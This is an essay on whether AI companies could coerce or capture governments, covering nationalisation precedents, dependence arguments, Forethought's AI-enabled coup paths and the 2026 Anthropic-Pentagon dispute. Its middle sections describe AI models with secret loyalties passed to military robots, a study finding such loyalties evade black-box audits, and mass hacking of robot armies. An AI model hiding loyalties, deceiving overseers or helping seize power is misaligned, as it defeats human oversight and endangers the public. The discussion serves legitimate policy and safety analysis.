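A government that wanted to keep an AI company's technology could nationalise the company instead of destroying it. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which supplies data software to the military, warned in March that Silicon Valley was heading for nationalisation if it took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. His reason was political, since companies that anger both workers and soldiers have few people left to defend them. Smith thinks that better public relations would not be enough. He expects any state to try to take some form of control over the most advanced AI once it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. One of his readers thought that if the government had to nationalise AI, it should nationalise satellites too, because Elon Musk had in effect been conducting foreign policy by choosing who could use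 Starlink.

The United States tried something like this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. He returned them, and the strike went ahead.

Congress could authorize the president to seize an AI company, but the company would be harder to run than a steel mill. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its researchers could resign. Officials might be able to seize its existing models in an afternoon, but they would need the researchers to build new ones.

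The steel case also shows that parts of a state can disagree, but Thompson mostly writes about the United States as if it had a single will. He does note that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth seemed to exceed his legal powers when he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The law covered only work under government contracts, so Amazon could still host Anthropic's models for other customers. Another of Smith's readers worried that a Democratic administration could use the same designation against SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril. Officials who expect to lose an election eventually have some reason to be careful, and companies that fear the next government have a strong reason to influence who wins.

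In 1952 President Truman obeyed the Supreme Court's ruling against his seizure of the steel mills, even though he commanded the army and the Court had no soldiers. This is evidence against the view that whoever controls the armed forces decides, and it is encouraging for a company that wants to challenge the government in court. The precedent wouldn't help a company that openly defied the courts, because the judges and the president would then be on the same side. A company whose allies controlled the presidency would be in a stronger position, because those allies would command the army.

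## The view that other company assets can replace force

The judges who stopped Truman had no soldiers, but they had a constitution that most Americans respected. A technology company can't count on that kind of respect. Some writers think its products work as well, because governments would find it hard to manage without them.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made this argument in "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs. He claimed that a handful of technology companies had come to rival states in geopolitical influence. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) describes an order in which power comes from control over data, algorithms and servers rather than from territory and military might.

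Bremmer's main example is what happened after 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump stormed the US Capitol. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his summary of the essay, he says that Facebook and Twitter soon removed Trump from their platforms, as did the payment companies PayPal and Stripe. Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. No government told them to do this, and in his view Congress and the courts were powerless to respond. He concludes that technology companies are sovereign in cyberspace, because they built it and write its rules. The East India Company and tycoons such as J. P. Morgan also had great political influence, but they worked in physical space and through governments.

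The example is weaker than he suggests. Police officers and National Guard troops cleared the Capitol, and Congress certified the election that night. The companies stopped Trump from posting, but he remained commander-in-chief for another two weeks. After he returned to the White House in 2025, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban.

Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, replied to Bremmer in *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing* (2022). He wrote that capital also depends on the state, though Marxists like to stress the state's dependence on capital. Elon Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and he had little choice but to accept the European Union's rules for it. Stephen Walt, in *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), also expected states to remain dominant. He noted that the number of independent states has grown steadily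 since 1945, because national groups still want the security and autonomy of governing themselves, which no company offers them.

Bremmer has since changed his mind about the future of companies' power. In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) he wrote that China had taken complete control of its technology firms since cracking down on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. American firms had become more powerful, and he still thought they could defy governments, as Musk did when he refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. But some of their leaders now wanted to capture the state instead of escaping it, partly because AI and other new technologies need state support to grow. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point, that colonial companies had their own armies but today's technology owners use the state to turn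 their property into territory. If so, the most ambitious owners are already looking for a way to borrow force, which suggests that they don't think their other assets can replace it.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Bremmer says more about how much companies own than about how ownership could make an unwilling government act. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) explained one way this can work, which they called "weaponized interdependence".

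The argument starts from how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to the banks, computers or companies that already have many connections, because a payment system or a social network is more useful when more people are on it. Over time, most traffic flows through a few hubs. Leaving is then difficult, because a customer who moves to a better service gains little unless everyone else moves too.

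Whoever controls a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first power the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, for example, carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments, so a bank without access to it still has its money but finds it much harder to send any abroad.

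Farrell and Newman describe the chokepoint effect as a power of states, though it looks like a good substitute for soldiers because it can hurt a target that no army could easily reach. They argue that companies built hubs to make money and inadvertently gave the governments with legal authority over them a way to coerce others. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 because European law required it to. Even governments need the right laws to use this power. The United States, for instance, could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other countries off.

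Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, used a broader definition, under which any "actor" can exploit its position in a network. A company could therefore do so too, but only while the government with authority over the hub allows it. In June 2026 the US government, rather than Anthropic, closed a chokepoint on Europeans by temporarily putting export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. The controls shocked Europe, according to Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute.

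Withholding also fails if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. Farrell and Newman say their theory doesn't apply to commodities with many suppliers and no need for a network. AI models are not quite commodities, but Planned Obsolescence describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. If one of them cut off a government today, the other two would readily take the contract.

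### Cotra's argument from dependence

Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, thinks this could change quickly. She first argues that people will need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is already happening in software, where AI can find so many security flaws that developers need AI to fix them in time. Auditors may need it to detect faster and subtler fraud. If small intelligent drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police might need drones and AI surveillance to prevent assassinations. Eventually every army would depend on AI to protect it from other armies' AI.

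At this point governments depend on AI but not on any particular company. The next step is a feedback loop in which AI does most of the work of improving AI. Suppose that one company is three months ahead of its rivals. At the present pace of progress, many customers would hardly notice that lead. If AI made research ten times faster, the same three months would be worth two and a half years of progress at the present pace. The rivals would reach the leader's current position three months later, but by then the leader would have moved far beyond it. The gap would shrink again only once progress slowed.

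Cotra thinks there is a good chance that such a lead would leave no other AI system or ordinary human institution able to defend people against the leader's AI. People might then have to rely on the leader's own AI, such as Claude, for protection against it. The police and the army would depend on a single company for their AI. If that company had trained its AI to serve the company's values or its chief executive's orders, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole US government. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military.

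Her argument has a problem with timing. Armies usually take years to adopt new equipment, and progress fast enough to give one company a huge lead would leave them little time to come to depend on that company. Slower progress would give them time, but the company's rivals would probably stay close behind. The argument is strongest if officials already use the company's products before progress speeds up, because a far more capable model could then reach them as a software update.

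This is plausible. Adam Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But the episode also complicates Cotra's argument, because the Pentagon was willing to punish a supplier it was still using in a war.

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies at the same level. She worries that a closer race would leave them less time to make their AI safe, and she doubts that anyone could keep them level precisely. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it, and in requiring them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The second requirement would come with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model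 to do otherwise. A third party would have to check that companies complied with both requirements.

The first remedy would stop a company from building a secret lead. It would also let people who want to exploit security flaws buy a model that can find them, so it would probably need exceptions, and a company planning a power grab would try to qualify for one. Nor would it guarantee that the company kept selling. The second remedy deals more directly with a model that obeys the wrong people, but it would work only if inspectors could distinguish a law-abiding model from one that merely behaves like one during inspections.

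### Withholding, damaging and being depended on

Bremmer, Farrell and Newman, and Cotra describe different mechanisms, which are easy to confuse because they can all involve the same company and data centres. A company can withhold a service, inflict damage or make others depend on it.

A company can put pressure on a government by withholding its services, as workers do in a strike. Segal thinks that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A country might well drop its digital tax as a result if it were small or had no other supplier, but the company would lose a customer. Withholding services is mostly a way to resist a government, because switching off judges' email, for example, would not make them sign the company's orders.

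An advantage of causing damage is that the victim doesn't have to be a customer. Segal says that if AI companies built superintelligence, they could seize power by launching cyberattacks, using political influence or making exotic new weapons. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, observes that no AI company has a quarter of a million soldiers, as the East India Company did, but says the success of drones in Ukraine suggests that an AI company may not need them.

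Mukunda also thinks companies can frighten politicians with money. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a Democratic primary in New York in 2026, some of it on opposing sides. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda argues that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. This threatens politicians' careers, but it is far from coercive force, because a politician can defy the industry and win, as this one did, and because the threat works only while elections decide who holds office.

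Dependence is potentially the most powerful mechanism, because the company may not have to threaten anyone. If a government can't run its police without the company's AI, the company can threaten to withhold it. If the AI also follows the company's instructions, the company can direct the police itself. It could then arrest someone who refused to obey, which it couldn't do just by withholding the AI. Bremmer thinks the cuts that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency made in 2025 weakened the US government so badly that it may come to depend on technology companies to fill the gaps.

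These writers also disagree about how much a company could achieve. Bremmer mainly claims that companies can make their own rules in digital space and resist governments that object. In one of the futures he imagined in 2021, a technological elite took over from states, but he doubted that states would give up power without resisting. Segal, Cotra and Noah Smith think that a company might gain enough power to take control of a state, and Smith imagined its chief executive as an emperor. All three say this would depend on AI far more capable than today's. None of them claims that a company could govern a large country with the products it sells now.

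### Commandeering the supplier

The main objection to all three mechanisms is that the company operates on a state's territory. Bremmer conceded in 2021 that the servers, data centres, money and people behind cyberspace are physical and that states control the places where they are. A government that needs a service can order the company to keep providing it, or take the company over.

States may even be more likely to take control of an AI company if they need its technology. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty*, published by an economics foundation in Liechtenstein, describes states capturing companies whose technology becomes critical, whereas the usual worry is that companies capture their regulators. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that officials could partially nationalise an AI company that took a wrong step, or "burn it to the ground". One of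 Cotra's readers thought nationalisation was much more likely than her scenario, and that the president's officials might then decide whose values the AI served.

The best reply is that know-how is harder to seize than buildings. A government that nationalised an AI company would still need its researchers to build new models. Segal says that the ability to develop models, and insight into their strengths and weaknesses, are found mainly in the leading companies. Bremmer wrote in 2025 that only the companies understand most of what their models can do. Officials might therefore be unable to trust a model they had seized.

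Thompson warns that a government would destroy a company that refused to submit, and know-how gives a company no protection against that. Drezner cites a report in which a TikTok insider said the Chinese government would rather destroy the company than let an American firm buy it.

Cotra's scenario also weakens the reply. If AI does most of the research, much of the know-how is in the model, which is a file that officials can copy. The government would then need far fewer of the company's researchers to continue the work. The company would be safer if it had trained the model to work only for the company's leaders, but it would have to do that before the officials arrived and without anyone reporting it.

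## The view that companies could borrow force from the state or build it

If a government put a model in charge of weapons and that model secretly served a company's leaders, those leaders could use an army the government had paid for, which is much more than protection for their know-how. The fullest account of how this might happen is Forethought's coup report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

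The three authors assume AI far beyond today's, better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and able to run robots that fully replace soldiers. Most of their argument depends on such robots. They say that people disagree widely about whether and when such AI will exist, but that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years.

### Four paths to a coup

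Today anyone who wants to stage a military coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. Davidson and his colleagues describe four ways automated weapons could remove that need.

One path is a flawed command structure. Suppose a rival power is threatening war and the army is buying robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and the designers never settle what the robots should do if his orders are illegal. He could then order them to seize the capital. This path is open mainly to presidents and generals. A company's chief executive is outside the chain of command, so robots with this flaw would not obey him.

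Secret loyalties suit a chief executive better. He would first replace his company's engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, one of which would eventually help design military robots. The robots would behave normally until he ordered a coup, and by the time the army tested them, the best chance to catch him might be long past.

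Anyone whose AI is much better at hacking than everyone else's, such as a company or a few officials, could use it to gain force. Hacking a whole army's robots at once would be more plausible if one company's AI had designed most of them in a rush, because many might share the same weaknesses. An attacker could then disable some and take over the rest.

In the last path, someone uses advanced AI to design and build their own military force quickly and in secret. A president might do this by abusing the rules for buying weapons, and a chief executive by converting his company's factories.

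A company's leader could therefore try three of the four paths. Forethought states that every path except the build-out requires the state to have deployed military AI first. So two of the leader's three options, planting a secret loyalty in the army's robots and hacking them, depend on a decision that only the government can make.

The authors doubt that governments will keep refusing to automate their armies, because an army that did not automate might lose to one that did. A plotter would not need the whole army either, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a tenth of the military's AI systems being secretly loyal might be enough, if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

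All of this is easier for someone whose AI is better than everyone else's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern the AI they use internally, describes a less dramatic version of this worry, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and, with nobody overseeing them, gradually use it to gather power.

### Hiding a loyalty from the buyer

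Davidson thinks companies have an advantage over presidents because they have the best models by default, whereas a president would have to interfere a good deal in the models' development to get them. But companies also have a large disadvantage. A president can openly demand loyal robots and claim a legitimate reason, while a chief executive has to keep the AI's loyalty to him secret for years. Somebody might invent a better test five years later and try it on a stored copy of the model, or an employee might look through the training records. Davidson suspects that until AI became extremely capable, a plotter who weighed the risks would conclude that he might well get caught.

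The variety of weapons adds to the difficulty. Davidson thinks an automated military would probably use hundreds of specialised systems to control different equipment, rather than one general model to fly every drone. The company's model would have to help design these systems so that the same few people controlled them all. Contractors would review the designs, and the armed forces already look for sabotage by Chinese spies. Davidson told Filan that he doesn't know whether it could be done.

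Outside audits may be less of an obstacle than hoped. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested black-box methods, which examine a model's behavior but not its inner workings, on models of three sizes that had been given secret loyalties. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model was supposed to serve, but it stayed low overall. Checking the training data, by contrast, reliably found the tampered examples.

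The company holds that data, so an auditor can see it only if the company cooperates or a law requires it. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the inside of the model, and wants governments to require this access before they buy. That would be a strong safeguard while people still do much of the work of training models, but a weaker one if the company's own AI did all of that work and also kept the records.

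Buying from several suppliers would help too, because one company's robots would then face robots it did not control. But the military would have to check who was behind each supplier. If three manufacturers all used the same AI company's models to design and run their robots, that company might be able to subvert all three. A further safeguard is to have junior officers each control a small group of robots, so that a general could reach a large force only through other people. This would be a good defence against a general, but it would do little against robots that were only pretending to obey their officers. The suggested safeguard against that danger is a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement.

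Filan offered another reason for hope. A chief executive who had built a model that could hide its loyalties should wonder whether it was also deceiving him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company would have tests that it had never taught the model to pass. But he agreed that a leader who worried about this would hesitate to spread his AI through the army, and that a coup would be much harder if he didn't.

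### A chief executive with factories

A company would not need military customers to build its own force. Forethought illustrates this with a scenario in which a company's AI takes over its AI research, which then speeds up. The AI learns to do other office work and then physical work, and the company replaces all its employees and makes years of technological progress in months. It raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. The government, concerned about the company's monopoly power, tries to break it up. The chief executive responds by ordering his robots to make an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" key military and government officials. He then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

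Almost everything in this story happens in public. The company can stay within the law until the chief executive gives his order, and it only has to keep the secret from then until the attack. The authors therefore think governments should judge machinery by what it could produce. If a factory that makes delivery robots could quickly and quietly switch to weapons, they think officials should oversee it almost as they would an arms factory.

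The government's behaviour is the least convincing part of the scenario. Its officials are worried enough to break the company up, but they have no AI of their own that could warn them about the drones or shoot them down. This makes sense only if the company has something close to a monopoly on advanced AI. If two rivals had models nearly as good, the government could turn to them. Davidson himself is cautious about such quick routes. He told Filan that a president setting up automated factories to arm himself would depend on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could achieve.

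William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reached a similar conclusion from economics in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think a leading company could build an automated military from scratch because AI could let industry keep doubling in size. At present, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all skilled work, that limit would disappear. Factories could make the parts for more factories, and robots could assemble more robots.

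They give this possibility only a couple of sentences, in a list of ways that power could become concentrated, and don't explain how the company would hide its army or defeat the existing one. Forethought's suggested answer to both questions is that the company would look like an ordinary manufacturer until it was ready. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that people would have to help build the first advanced robots, which would make the start relatively gradual. An attentive government could use that time. How much time it would have depends on how quickly anyone could make weapons in such numbers.

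A company that succeeded would have coercive force of its own and would not need a substitute.

### Working for the military

So far the relationship between AI companies and the US military has been legal and increasingly close. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, intelligence and logistics. All four agreements also provided for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

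The companies were also to advise the military. An excerpt in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes exercises in which they would forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the claim behind these exercises dubious. If the department learned about the models' dangers mainly from the companies selling them, it would be in a weak position to judge the models or the companies.

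AI companies have also worked with weapons makers. OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril in December 2024 to improve defences against drones, and Meta announced one in May 2025 to develop headsets for soldiers. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned Meta's chief technology officer, OpenAI's chief product officer, a senior Palantir executive and OpenAI's former research chief as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They joined part-time to advise on technology, not to lead troops. The commissions give them contacts and a uniform, but also put them under military orders, which a plotter would want to avoid.

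Shareholdings also give the state power over companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets used in weapons, and became its largest shareholder. The following month the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel. Such stakes could harm the public, because officials may become reluctant to regulate a company the state partly owns, or may favour it over its rivals.

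On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. It said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier (OpIndia, *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*). On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to the AI portal where its staff could already use Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

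The Pentagon had good reason to worry about lock-in. Claude had been the only frontier model cleared for its classified networks, and some of Anthropic's technology stayed in use after the designation because operations depended on it, OpIndia reported. By September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So the military could replace even a supplier it had relied on in wartime, but it needed several months and willing competitors.

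The government has some access to models that it can run and study itself. Nvidia's deal covers its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. These models would help if a company withdrew its service, but they would protect less well against a company whose private models were far better. Competition between AI models also doesn't reduce other kinds of dependence. SpaceX, for example, sells the Pentagon AI through xAI, but it also launches military satellites and runs Starlink, and replacing Grok wouldn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on those services.

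### From soldiers to manufacturers

In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the town of Lyptsi with armed ground robots and drones. The machines overran the positions and cleared mines with no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield. A 2026 essay in the magazine Palladium describes the attack as a sign of a wider change in who holds political power. According to the essay, if machines do more of the fighting, rulers will depend less on the public and more on the companies that make the machines.

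The essay's best evidence is about bargaining. During the war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and each drone ended up costing twice as much. Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, began as a $70 million contract, of which Google's share was $9 million. It grew to $1.5 billion, with nearly $800 million going to Palantir. Palladium argues that such software is hard to change or replace without the engineers who built it, and that companies are pressing to keep ownership of important algorithms and data.

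These advantages help a company as a seller, but they don't give it command. SpaceX could charge more for the drones' connection, but the military still decided where the drones went. Soldiers also controlled the robots at Lyptsi, steering them from a distance, so the brigade risked fewer lives but still needed people willing to fight.

The argument makes a stronger case that the public would lose power than that companies would gain it. A ruler with obedient robots would have less to fear from strikes and uprisings. He would also have less to fear from the company that supplied them if he could buy robots elsewhere or keep his own running without its help.

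### Where selling ends and command begins

Pete Hegseth complained to senators that Anthropic's limits on the use of its models were like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. Anthropic had asked only for a veto over two uses, which is less control than the comparison implies.

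One way to tell whether a supplier has command of a weapon is to ask what the weapon would do if the supplier and a general gave it opposite orders. If it followed the general, the supplier would still be a seller, however rich. If it did nothing, the supplier would have a veto. The supplier would have command only if the weapon followed its order and the general couldn't stop it. Britain openly gave the East India Company the right to raise armies, but the published American agreements give companies no similar right.

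Boeing could hardly gain command of an aircraft by accident, because an air force pilot decides when to fire. An AI system that selects targets makes part of that decision, and the company that trained it has shaped how it decides and may also update it. Command could therefore pass to a supplier without any change in the contract, and perhaps without the military noticing.

Advice is harder to classify. Forethought imagines an army whose officers mostly consult the same AI system. Whoever controlled the system could have every copy tell its officers at the same moment that a coup had already succeeded and that they should support it. The officers could still refuse, so this isn't command, but they would be deciding based on what the plotter wanted them to believe.

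The military's obvious defence against its suppliers is to insist on models that follow orders. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon sought AI with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, though this does not prove that OpenAI supplied it. A model that rarely refuses gives its maker less power to veto how the military uses it. It would also be more useful to a president planning a coup, which is why Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders. A government that protects itself from its suppliers in this way makes a flawed command structure more likely.

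The May agreements allow "lawful operational use", a limit that helps only if someone other than the commander can decide what is lawful. TechSpot reported that several of the companies have said nobody will use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Outsiders have had little means of checking whether the contracts prohibit these uses. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had announced the deals while giving "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

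## Whether governments can still make technology companies comply

When Anthropic turned down terms that other AI companies later accepted, the US government tried to force it to accept them. The attempt has lasted most of 2026 and is the best evidence so far of what a powerful state can make an AI company do. The fullest public account of how it began is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the order, but neither side disputed most of the facts.

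### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. When Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, it already had a Top Secret clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting. The company's usage policy for military customers was looser than its public one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk.

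In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause.

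The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who would decide. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably object to that. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two limits, because it could not see how the department used Claude.

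### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. He also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with calling its maker a supply-chain risk.

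The department never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided whether it could have worked. The government normally uses the law to get priority on goods that a company already makes. Using it to rewrite a company's terms, or to make its engineers retrain a model, would have been much more contentious.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments that relied on it up to six months to do so, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Three days later, the department wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation.

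More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement of the measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. It made these estimates for a lawsuit, and a court suspended most of the measures within a month.

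Hegseth's deadline was compellence in Schelling's sense, and it failed. Carrying out the threat gave the department nothing it had asked for, which may be why it kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The government still wanted Anthropic's product while calling the company a danger. In April Anthropic offered several agencies its new Mythos model, and senior White House officials discussed working together on it.

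### Two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The California case concerned a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage military systems. Judge Lin blocked the designation under that law on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, and ruled against the government in August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond what the law allowed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which supports Dean Ball's view that the department should simply have cancelled the contract.

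The government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. A new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. This testing partly addresses Ajeya Cotra's worry that a powerful model could reach officials as a routine update, although the tests would have to be good enough to find a secret loyalty.

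The Washington case concerned a designation under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

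On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic said that this required malice, which nobody had found. The majority thought it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. Claude had refused some requests from government users, though *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malice.

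The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the appeals court majority in Washington found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Anthropic refused the term and criticised the department in the same few weeks, so the two motives are hard to separate. The scale of the punishment supports Lin's finding, but the appeals court was judging a narrower measure, which looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

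Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the department for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worried about where the Washington ruling would lead, and asked whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off the government for not paying its bills would now be a supply-chain risk. If so, the government has gained a powerful way to punish, without soldiers, any supplier that might refuse its demands.

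### The position in December 2026

The department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Contractors have to remove Claude from military work only if the department tells them to in writing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. At the start of December the court had not announced a decision, the California injunction still blocked one designation, and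 the other was still in force.

Anthropic has not been ruined. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised in a listing. The next day Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two uses in the court record. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

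So far, the outcome has been closer to the milder one Thompson mentioned than to submission or destruction. The government has replaced Anthropic with companies that accepted its terms, and Anthropic, which had plenty of other customers, has kept its two limits.

### Four shorter confrontations

Other governments have used harsher methods. Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, the regulator told Apple and Google to remove an app made by supporters of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader. The app told people which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Both companies refused for weeks. According to a 2022 Washington Post investigation, security agents then went to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and told her to have the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under a false name, but the agents found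 her there. Both companies removed the app on the first day of voting.

In Brazil, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered Elon Musk's social network X to block user accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block X throughout the country. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Musk's Starlink and took money from them to pay X's fines. X then blocked the user accounts, appointed a new representative and paid the remaining fines, and Moraes let it return on 8 October.

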